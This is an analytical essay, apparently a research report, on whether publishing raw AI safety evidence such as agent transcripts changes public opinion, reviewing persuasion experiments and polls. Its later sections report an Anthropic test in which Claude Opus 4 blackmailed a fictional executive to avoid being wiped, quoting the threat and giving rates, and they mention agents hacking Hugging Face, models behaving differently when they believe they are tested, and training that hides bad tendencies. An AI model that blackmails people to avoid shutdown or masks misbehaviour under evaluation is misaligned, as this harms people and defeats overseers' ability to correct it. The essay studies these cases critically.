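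The parallel is loose because the brain picture was decoration and gave readers no information about whether scanners can catch liars. Anthropic's graph is part of the evidence for the claim beside it, so a reader who understands it has a reason to be moved. The brain studies also measured agreement with a scientific claim rather than fear. They are good grounds for doubting that a technical picture must be persuasive, but they can't show how much an informative one would worry people.

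### The tone of the words

A raw chain of thought can sound human, like the "OH MY GOD!" from the Hugging Face attack. People who favour releasing raw records might expect this human tone to alarm readers.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment, which used descriptions of AI rather than the models' own output. The researchers took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, and edited each set into two versions that differed in their use of anthropomorphic language, which attributes human capacities to something that is not human. For example, people who read one version were told that nobody understands how the models "think", while those who read the other were told that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The participants, all living in the United States,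 read seven or eight pages in one version. Before and after reading, they answered questions about responsibility for AI harms, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, the value of safety testing and AI's effect on society.

The human-sounding language made little or no difference. With both technologies pooled, the results favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data would be if an effect existed with how likely they would be if it didn't. This let them find evidence that there was no effect, which is stronger than merely failing to detect one. Even so, people may react differently to an agent's exclamation during a break-in than to a journalist's choice of verb in a calm explainer.

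### What a frightening text can do

Hou and colleagues included another group to check that a single sitting could change opinions at all. Its 97 members read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from a white paper on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings after he left Google, and an Anthropic report on its own safety experiments. In one of those experiments, a Claude model had threatened to reveal an executive's affair. This material was closer to safety evidence than anything participants received in the other AI studies here, but it was a written report rather than raw records.

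After reading the packet, people rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing was 0.32 points lower. The researchers found no clear change in worry about losing control of AI, but that result may be misleading because they asked different questions before and after. The earlier questions included whether AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones included whether humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later claims were harder to accept.

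Worry about loss of control fell by only 0.14 points in the Doomsday group, which read the packet, compared with about 0.35 among people who read ordinary articles on language models. By that comparison, the packet left its readers about 0.2 points more worried. The same subtraction raises the other two effects to about half a point, because readers of the ordinary articles had become slightly more positive about AI. Hou's team did not test these differences, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the packet had a larger effect than its readers' before-and-after scores indicate.

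The packet may also have made people describe a chatbot in more human terms. The team calls the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor is 2.67, which is in the range defined as inconclusive in the paper's appendix, so the finding needs replicating.

On the main measures, then, opinions changed with a text's content but not with its tone. Reports can convey frightening content as well as transcripts can. The packet cannot show how much of the change came from Anthropic's experiments rather than from Hinton or the white paper, or whether the full records of those experiments would have had any further effect.

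The study also gives a rare measure of how well people understood what they read. Participants took a nine-question test, and the researchers excluded anyone with fewer than seven right answers. Of the 100 people given the Doomsday packet, 97 passed, compared with 162 of the 200 given plainly worded articles on language models. The two groups took different tests, which may not have been equally hard. Still, almost a fifth of the people paid to read the language-model articles failed, and an agent's transcript is far harder to follow.

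### Arguments with no records at all

People can also change their estimate of the danger without seeing any test results. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

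In surveys before and after, participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who could be matched across both surveys, the median rose from 50% to 70%, which is a single step from the "40–60%" range to "60–80%". The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

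The event had no control group, and its audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker co-wrote both the book and the study. Although the survey was anonymous, attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible pressure. The result shows that a willing audience's opinions can move within about an hour, but not that the argument alone moved them, or that the general public would respond the same way.

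Estimates rose more among people who had heard less about the subject. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, with an average rise of 12 percentage points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The groups are small, but if the pattern holds, the people most open to raw evidence would also have the most trouble reading it.

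Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found no clear change in specialists' concern about AI after they read warnings about powerful technology. He surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as the baseline, was a *Wired* article on AI misuse that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to establish an effect.

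This is weak evidence that experts cannot be persuaded. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, many times larger than the format effects in the video and brain-image experiments. Asking the same people before and after makes smaller effects detectable, but not one as small as 0.1 standard deviations.

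When asked what was least plausible in the reading, one of Field's respondents wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." This is only one comment, but it suggests that raw records might help to persuade technically trained sceptics who dismiss essays as storytelling. They could read a log and might take it more seriously. Field's survey could not test this because none of its four readings was a log.

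### From worry to policy

Support for policy is the outcome with the least evidence. Among the AI studies, the Harvard survey came closest to measuring it, with a question on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Because so many people agreed at the start, there was little room for new support to show up. The question also didn't mention any specific government measure, and people who want a danger treated as a priority can still disagree about what to do.

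In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, video raised agreement by 0.08 standard deviations more than a transcript did. Many of the advertisements in that experiment promoted specific policies, on subjects such as healthcare and the minimum wage. Views on the minimum wage are probably more settled than views on AI regulation, so a record of an AI incident might have more effect. It might also have less, because unlike those advertisements it doesn't include a policy to support. Someone disturbed by the Hugging Face attack could reasonably want a pause in training, stricter security or just better tests.

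Judging by the indirect evidence, a more direct record probably makes people surer that an event took place, but its extra effect on their opinions is probably small, perhaps around a tenth of a standard deviation. That effect could be negative if the record is long and the report is well written. Nobody has yet measured this with AI safety evidence, and none of these studies compared the effect of a single story with that of the counts in a report.

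### An experiment that would settle the matter

A direct test would give each of four groups a different version of the same incident: a written report, the report with some verbatim excerpts, the full transcript, or a video of the run. The incident would need to be little known and the run short enough to read in half an hour, which rules out much of the Hugging Face material.

The report would have to include every important fact in the transcript. Otherwise, the transcript might worry people more only because the report left out the worst part. Such omissions are a good reason to distrust company reports, but they are a separate issue from the effect of format. A fifth group should read an ordinary article about AI, because Hou's team found that opinions drift even among people who read nothing frightening.

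Researchers should use several incidents, as Wittenberg's team used 72 clips, so that the result does not depend on one strange case. The full record of at least one incident should be reassuring, as it might be for Anthropic's file-emptying episode. If every record were alarming, researchers could not show that raw evidence calms people.

Half of each group would learn that the material came from the developer, and half that it came from an independent evaluator. If raw records work mainly by overcoming distrust, they should make more difference for whichever source readers trust less. Everyone would then answer the same questions about whether the incident happened, what it involved, how worried they are about AI, how likely they think severe harm is, and whether they support specific measures, such as a legal duty to release incident logs.

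The researchers should also keep everyone in the analysis, including people who gave up on the transcript, because some people would also give up on publicly released records. Excluding those who fail a comprehension test, as Hou's team did, would leave only the most patient readers in the transcript group and make transcripts look more effective than they are.

The indirect evidence suggests planning for a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is

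n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when no difference exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does. With d at 0.1, and before rounding those two numbers, n comes to about 1,570. Because the formula divides by d squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of people.

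| Difference to detect, in standard deviations | People needed in each group | An effect of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99 | The original brain-image result |
| 0.27 | 216 | Video against transcript, on belief that an event was real |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | Video against transcript, on agreement with a claim |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | Half the effect of video on agreement |

McCabe and Castel's experiment had only about 54 people with the picture and 54 without it. A study that size can reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation, and a smaller effect will tend to reach significance only when chance exaggerates it. A small study of AI transcripts could easily produce a famous result that, like theirs, later fails to replicate.

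The four main groups would have 1,570 people each, or 6,280 in total, and the group given the ordinary article would bring the study to 7,850. At the $16.50 that Hou's team paid each participant, the four main groups would cost about $104,000 before fees. Comparing every format with every other would require a stricter significance threshold and about 2,400 people per group, so the researchers would do better to choose one main comparison in advance, between the report and the full transcript.

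Varying the source does not increase the number of people needed for the main comparison between formats, since each format group contains both versions. Testing whether the source changes the effect of the format would take many more. If the transcript's advantage were 0.1 standard deviations larger for one source than for the other, detecting this would take four times as many people, or about 25,000 across the four formats. Asking participants how worried they are beforehand would reduce the number needed. If their earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7, the main comparison would need about 800 people in each group instead of 1,570. The researchers could run the first survey a week earlier, so that participants were less likely to repeat their answers just to be consistent.

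A second survey several weeks after the reading would show whether any effect lasts. Field measured opinions only in the short term, as did Hou's team, and the Harvard survey ended with the event. If 30% of participants did not return, each group would need to start with about 2,240 people to keep 1,570.

The persuasion claim would pass this test if people who received the transcript were still more worried after several weeks than people who received the report. But the group that read a report with excerpts might be just as worried as the transcript group. Companies could then publish the persuasive material while keeping nearly all of the record private, and the argument for full release would depend on verification.

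## Did public opinion move when raw evidence came out?

Experiments can change the format while holding the facts constant, but most last about an hour and don't show what happens when a record becomes news. Some real events come close to filling that gap because officials or journalists first described something in words and the raw material came out later. If raw material has an effect of its own, opinion should have moved more after the release than after the description.

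### Abu Ghraib

On 16 January 2004, the US military announced in a one-paragraph press release that it was investigating reports of detainee abuse in Iraq. The release did not name the prison or describe the abuse. On 20 March, a general told reporters in Baghdad that six soldiers faced charges including cruelty, assault and indecent acts. Neither statement attracted much attention. On 28 April, CBS broadcast photographs the soldiers had taken at Abu Ghraib prison, and within days the story was on front pages around the world.

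The size of the shift in opinion depended on the question. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who thought the military effort in Iraq was going well fell from 55% in late April to 46% in early May, but the share who thought using force had been the right decision fell only from 54% to 51%. When Gallup asked whether the war had been worth fighting, 50% said yes in a poll that began four days after the broadcast, and 44% said yes a week later.

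Some of the shift faded quickly. By mid-June, 57% told Pew that the military effort was going well, slightly more than before the photographs, and 55% said the decision to use force had been right. Gallup's figure took longer to recover, staying at about 46% through June and returning to about half in late August. Low exposure can't explain the modest shift, because about three-quarters of Americans told Pew in May that they had seen the pictures. Despite the shock, about seven in ten people in an early May ABC News/Washington Post poll opposed the most obvious political remedy, forcing out the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld.

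Even these modest shifts may overstate the effect of the photographs. The January press release contained almost none of the facts, so the public first learned what had happened in April, when it also saw the pictures. Two days after the broadcast, the *New Yorker* published long, detailed extracts from the army's internal investigation. April 2004 was also the deadliest month for American troops since the invasion.

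A few months earlier, testimony without photographs had changed answers to the same Gallup question at least as much. In late January, David Kay, who had led the search for banned weapons in Iraq, told senators that the intelligence about them had been wrong, which undercut the main reason for the war. The share of respondents who thought the war worth fighting fell from 59% in mid-January to 49% at the end of the month. The Abu Ghraib pictures were probably most important for getting attention. They made the abuse a major story overnight, which two official statements had failed to do.

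### The Snowden documents

The comparison is cleaner for one of the programmes exposed by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). In May 2006, *USA Today* reported that the NSA was collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans. Two of the phone companies it named denied taking part, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm their role. In June 2013, the *Guardian* published a secret court order that Snowden had leaked. The order required part of Verizon, one of the two companies that had denied taking part, to hand over all its customers' call records daily.

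Gallup polled Americans on the collection of phone records shortly after each story. In 2006, 43% approved and 51% disapproved. In 2013, 37% approved and 53% disapproved, although the question now covered internet communications too. Disapproval was only two points higher after seven years and the publication of the order itself. Opinion moved more within each party, with approval falling among Republicans and rising among Democrats after the presidency passed from a Republican to a Democrat.

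Opinion changed more on the broader question of whether the government's anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties. The share of Americans who told Pew they had gone too far rose from 32% in October 2010 to 47% in July 2013. It is hard to say how much of that rise came from seeing documents, because Pew's earlier poll was almost three years old and the leaks also revealed previously unreported programmes. As newspapers published more of the material, approval of the government's data collection fell from 50% in July 2013 to 40% the following January. By September 2014, with Islamic State in the news, the share who thought anti-terrorism policies had gone too far had fallen back to 35%.

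The leaked court order did more to verify the surveillance. In February 2013, the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their communications. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of the Verizon business named in the order, so it could show that the government was collecting its records, and it sued within a week of the leak. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme, and the next month Congress voted to end it. The 2006 article had described the same programme but did not provide a document that a court could use.

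### Opinion on AI before July 2026

The July disclosures about the Hugging Face attack are a weaker test than either of these cases because little raw material followed OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, and excerpts from the agents' reasoning came out only in late August. Polls taken since then can show whether opinion changed after news of the attack, but very little about the effect of raw records.

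Americans had also become more pessimistic about AI before any of this happened. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found in March that 55% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, found a similar rise. The share who said AI does more harm than good went from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Semafor had reported the results by 29 July, so most or all of the interviews probably took place before OpenAI's announcement. Gallup's figure is far lower than Quinnipiac's mainly because Gallup also offered the answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose.

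Other polls from the first half of the year found plenty of unease. In a Fox News poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 59% said AI was moving too quickly. In an NBC News poll reported by the Washington Times (2026), 57% of voters thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll by the magazine *The Argument* in which 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct.

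### Opinion after the disclosures

When Quinnipiac repeated its harm question in September, 53% expected more harm than good, a result that *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) describes as little changed. Reuters/Ipsos asked a question closer to the subject of the disclosures. In October, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, about the same as in August 2025.

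YouGov polled Americans for the *Economist* before and after OpenAI's announcement. *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) reported that, in a poll that ended on 1 June, about three-quarters judged AI incapable of making ethical decisions. In late July, four to six days after the announcement and a month before the excerpts came out, 73% said they did not trust AI to make such decisions (YouGov, 2026).

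In a YouGov poll in May, 71% said that AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026), while in late July 63% told YouGov that it was advancing too quickly. The apparent fall probably reflects a difference in the wording or the answer options, since news of a break-in by runaway agents is unlikely to have made people more relaxed about the pace of AI. In late September the figure was 64% in a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

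By contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern. In its poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If the share of people who see the risks as very serious rose quickly while answers to Quinnipiac's harm question stayed flat, people may have come to see the dangers as more serious without changing their view of how AI will affect their own daily lives. But the rise also came in the month when technology executives were publicly calling for a slowdown.

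The remaining polls have no earlier results to compare with. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In October, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a reprint of ABC's report on its poll with the *Washington Post* and Ipsos. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of it causing human extinction. An effect of the disclosures would be easiest to see in the hacking figure, since hacking is what OpenAI's agents did, but without the same question from the spring, nobody can tell whether 73% is high.

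Two surveys took place partly or wholly in July. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked mostly the same people the same questions in the spring and summer, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports both sets of answers. The second round ended on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and two days before OpenAI's. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a larger survey, with some interviews before OpenAI's disclosure and some after.

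The table lists the polls in order of fieldwork, with the questions shortened. The last column compares each poll with OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. All samples are American.

| Poll | Fieldwork, 2026 | Who answered | Question and answer | Before or after 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, in RealClearPolling | January | Voters | Pace of AI: 59% too quick | Before |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adults | Impact on the US over ten years: 42% negative | Before |
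| NBC News, in The Washington Times | 27 February–3 March | 1,000 registered voters | Costs or benefits greater: 57% costs | Before |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | More harm or more good in daily life: 55% harm. Concerned about AI: 80% | Before |
| Economist/YouGov, in Tech Newsday | May | Adults | Pace of AI: 71% too fast | Before |
| Economist/YouGov, in Weimer | 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | AI and ethical decisions: about 75% think it incapable | Before |
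| *The Argument*, in Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI: 27% likely | Before |
| Bentley-Gallup, in Gallup | Results out by 29 July | Adults | More harm, more good or equal: 39% harm | Probably before |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults | Impact on the US over ten years: 39% negative | Before |
| Rutgers | 5 July–1 August | 5,154 adults, opt-in sample | Worried about AI: 50% | Both |
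| Economist/YouGov, in YouGov | 25–27 July | 1,559 adult citizens | Pace of AI: 63% too quick. Trust AI on ethical decisions: 73% no | After |
| CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Worried that AI will act on its own to harm people: most | After |
| Economist/YouGov, in YouGov | 18–21 September | Adult citizens | Risks very serious: 53% of Democrats, 29% of Republicans | After |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI: 64% too quick | After |
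| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Released 30 September | Adults | More harm or more good in daily life: 53% harm. Concerned about threat to human survival: 73% | After |
| Reuters/Ipsos | October | Voters | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future: 62% agree | After |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Good or bad for society: 57% bad. High risk of human extinction: 33% | After |

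The polls in this table asked different questions, so differences between their results don't necessarily show a change in opinion. The first Quinnipiac poll found that 80% were concerned about AI in general, and the second found that 73% were concerned about human survival. In both, 38% were "very concerned". In June, *The Argument* asked registered voters whether extinction was likely, and 27% said it was. The October poll asked all adults whether the risk was high, and 33% said it was. A person can reasonably call a one-in-ten chance of extinction a high risk without thinking extinction is likely.

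Only repeated questions give a fair comparison, and even these can miss small changes. Quinnipiac's March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was about the same, the margin on the difference between the two polls is about 4.7 points. The true change behind the measured two-point fall could therefore be anything from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three. That rules out a repeat of the previous year's 11-point rise, but pessimism could still have increased slightly after the attack.

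### Too many causes at once

Even if the polls had shown a clear rise in concern, it would be hard to attribute that rise to raw evidence. Most people who heard about the attack must have learned of it from news summaries, and the few verbatim passages were in a long technical report. The report came out after five weeks of coverage of OpenAI's admission, so anyone who read an excerpt had probably read several articles first.

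Other causes, most obviously worry about jobs, were also at work in the same months. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, includes interviews about the AP-NORC results. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned the film *Terminator*. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, was most troubled by what AI might do to children. Both might well have said AI was developing too fast even if no agent had attacked Hugging Face.

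Opinion can move a lot for other reasons, as it did on data centres. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Among the 1,241 people who took part in both surveys, it rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). The whole increase came before OpenAI's announcement.

Among opponents of a local data centre in Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. These reasons had little to do with agents escaping control, but they were the only three Quinnipiac offered, so the poll can't show whether anyone objected because they feared AI itself. A researcher who took opposition to data centres as a sign of worry about AI safety would still have found a sharp rise in concern that no safety disclosure had caused.

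By autumn there had also been resignations from AI companies and warnings from their executives. Quinnipiac's introduction to its September results referred to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which covers both the incidents and what executives said about them. The two are hard to separate because the executives' warnings drew on the incidents. If a reader became worried after a chief executive cited the attack, the attack was part of the cause, but the agents' transcripts may not have contributed.

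The Rutgers survey ran from 5 July to 1 August, so its researchers could still compare people who answered before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July with people who answered on or after that day. If interviews were spread evenly, about 2,900 people answered before the announcement and 2,200 after it, enough to reliably detect a change of about four points. However, people who answer an online survey in its first days may differ from those who answer in its last. The comparison would also test only the effect of the news, but few of the other causes could have changed much in under a month.

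To separate the effect of raw evidence from the effect of news, a poll would have to ask people what they had seen. Pew asked about the Abu Ghraib photographs within two weeks, but no pollster appears to have published results broken down by whether people had heard of the Hugging Face attack or read any of the agents' words. Annenberg asked how much people had heard about AI in general, and the answers barely changed between spring and summer. If Annenberg surveyed the same panel again, it could compare how opinion changed among people who had read excerpts and among those who had only heard the news. People who seek out excerpts are unusual, but their answers from before the attack would show how much they already differed from the rest of the panel.

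### Why the headline figures barely moved

Concern may have stayed flat on some questions because it had reached a ceiling. In September, 91% of Americans told Quinnipiac that it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, so disclosure could not have raised that figure much. A ceiling is a less convincing explanation for the harm question. Nearly half the public had yet to say that AI would do more harm than good, and the share who did say so had risen by 11 points in the year to March. The remaining people may have been harder to persuade, but that resistance would have had to set in quite suddenly to explain the flat figures.

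The Reuters/Ipsos question has a different limit, because it asked whether AI "could" get out of control. Someone who already thought so in 2025 had no stronger answer to give in October 2026, even if the attack had raised their estimate of the danger from one in a hundred to one in ten. A question that asked for a probability, as the Harvard survey of a book audience did, would have shown that increase.

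Low exposure is a better explanation in the case of raw evidence. Suppose that one in ten adults read the agents' own words, which is a generous guess, and that doing so changed the answers of about 4% of those readers, roughly the effect of video in the experiments on political messages. The national figure would then rise by 0.4 points. Detecting that change reliably would take two polls of about 245,000 people each, even with perfectly random samples. Quinnipiac polled 1,397 people in March. National polls would therefore look flat whether or not the excerpts affected the people who read them.

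This does not explain why news of the attack made so little difference, since far more people must have heard about that. In Annenberg's summer survey, three-quarters of adults had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Perhaps the attack did not seem relevant to the survey questions. It harmed a company that most people have never used, and Quinnipiac's question about harm concerned people's own day-to-day lives. People also may not have seen runaway agents as the main danger, even after the attack. In September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents.

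People may also have changed how much they care about AI without changing what they believe about it. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A disclosure could have doubled that share without changing anyone's mind about the danger, because 25% of all voters, almost everyone who thought extinction likely, left AI out of their top two. The title's claim that these people "don't care" is too strong, because a voter can care about AI and still put two other issues ahead of it.

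Nobody can say whether public opinion moved, because *The Argument* ran its poll before the attack and a comparison would need a later poll that asked the same question. The data-centre results suggest that people can become more opposed to something AI companies want to build without becoming more pessimistic about AI. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error.

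Some people may not treat AI as a political priority because they see nobody to vote for. In Ipsos (2026), the full results of the October poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, the highest figure for any of the 13 issues listed. Theusch told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." If that feeling is common, more disturbing evidence could deepen people's worry without changing their votes.

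A flat average can also hide large changes that cancel out, as it did with the NSA's phone records. Rutgers found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46%, almost unchanged from late 2024. But confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Anger about AI grew from 19% to 30% over the same period. Most of these changes probably have more to do with the change of president and nearly two years of other news than with the July disclosures. But if a transcript alarmed Democrats and made Republicans suspect a campaign for regulation, the national figure might not change.

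## How can a raw record mislead its readers?

A genuine, complete transcript can still mislead readers. Often they lack information from outside the record, such as the number of other runs or how hard testers tried to provoke the behaviour. In other cases the record itself is faulty, because a model's written reasoning leaves out what drove its behaviour or an agent has tampered with its own transcript.

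### One bad run out of 1,000

Suppose a developer runs the same test 1,000 times, the model threatens its user in one run, and the public sees only that transcript. Readers learn that the behaviour is possible but learn very little about how common it is, because they could have been shown a similar transcript if the model had made threats in 900 runs.

If p is the true rate of the behaviour, the chance that a search of n runs turns up at least one case is

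1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares this chance, for 1,000 runs, with the chance that a single run picked at random is bad.

| True rate of the behaviour | Chance that a search of 1,000 runs finds a bad one | Chance that one run picked at random is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 1% |
| 1 in 2 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

A publisher who searches enough runs for a bad one will almost certainly find one, whether the true rate of bad runs is one in 100 or one in two, so readers can't infer the rate from the search's success. If a single run picked at random turned out to be bad, that would be much better evidence, since this result is 50 times as likely at the higher rate. Readers therefore need to know how the publisher picked the run as well as what happened in it.

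Even the full count leaves some doubt about the true rate. One bad run in 1,000 gives an estimated rate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval is about one in 40,000 to one in 180. Even at 0.1%, a model that handled a million tasks a day would misbehave about a thousand times a day, if those tasks resembled the test. A company that wants to reassure people can also hide a problem by choosing which runs to publish. If its model misbehaves in a tenth of its runs, the company can publish only runs from the other nine-tenths.

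### An email threatening blackmail

In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model had resorted to blackmail in a test. A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* gave the details, along with results for 16 models from several companies. In the test, the model controlled an email account at a fictional company. It could learn from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to wipe the AI system at 5 p.m. In one run, Opus 4 told him that his wife and the board would receive details of the affair if he went ahead. It added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

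Someone who saw only that email might not realise that the executive was fictional, and would not know that the testers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Background emails made blackmail look like the only way to prevent the shutdown. They implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that anyone who replaced him would agree with him.

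The rates depended heavily on the prompt. In the main version, Opus 4 faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and it attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. With the threat of replacement but no conflicting goal, it did so in 86. When the testers removed both, no model blackmailed anyone. Adding a few instructions to the main version, including one not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, cut the rate from 96% to 37%.

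The headlines left out much of this context. According to Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, headlines said that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". People she knew called the result "scary", while Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, counted it among the card's "most entertaining details". Some coverage was careful, such as a May report in Fortune (2025) that the test was "fictional and highly contrived" and left the model only two real options. Anthropic also faced a backlash on social media over the tests, and Goldman worried that this would lead other companies to disclose less. She wanted more openness and more context, but admitted that nobody seemed to have worked out how to provide both.

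### Was the test too contrived?

If testers block every honest option, the result may reflect their ingenuity more than the model's character. Anthropic partly accepts this objection, acknowledging that the prompt put the affair and the shutdown side by side, which may have made the model inclined to use everything it had been given. The company's harshest description, "extremely contrived", is easy to misapply to the blackmail test. It refers to a separate test in which the model could let the executive die.

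Anthropic replies that it contrived the scenario on purpose. It left the models only one way out so that testers could count one kind of misbehaviour and compare models. The company wanted early warning of a problem it had not yet seen in real use, and it thought similar situations could arise as people give agents more authority.

Anthropic also offers some evidence that the model was not just playing along with an obvious fiction. In another 500 runs, Anthropic included a notice telling Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the 107 runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of the 324 runs where it said it was in a test. More realistic scenarios might therefore produce more blackmail.

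This evidence is weaker than it looks. The testers did not assign the model to believe one thing or the other, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, and the model may not have acted on its stated verdict. The notice also seems to have changed the model's behaviour. Even if all 69 runs without a verdict had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would have been 30%, compared with at least 86% without the notice. The notice was one short paragraph in the prompt, which someone reading only the threatening email would not have seen.

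*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends contrived tests but calls for a measure of how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards drastic action. Readers could then compare the test prompt with the prompts that businesses use. The 96% blackmail rate shows that Anthropic's training had not reliably ruled out blackmail, but without that comparison it gives readers almost no idea how often an AI office assistant would try it.

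### From 96% to zero

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. A longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces the original behaviour to earlier safety training, which consisted mostly of chat and included no practice at using tools such as email. In the blackmail scenario, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

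A perfect score can mislead as easily as an alarming email. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the test lowered the misbehaviour rate on the test itself but did not improve results on a broader set of checks. They call this risky because it makes bad tendencies harder to detect without removing them. Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Even a thousand transcripts of Sonnet 4.5 declining to blackmail anyone would be poor evidence of its general conduct, and readers could not tell from them that it had been trained on similar scenarios.

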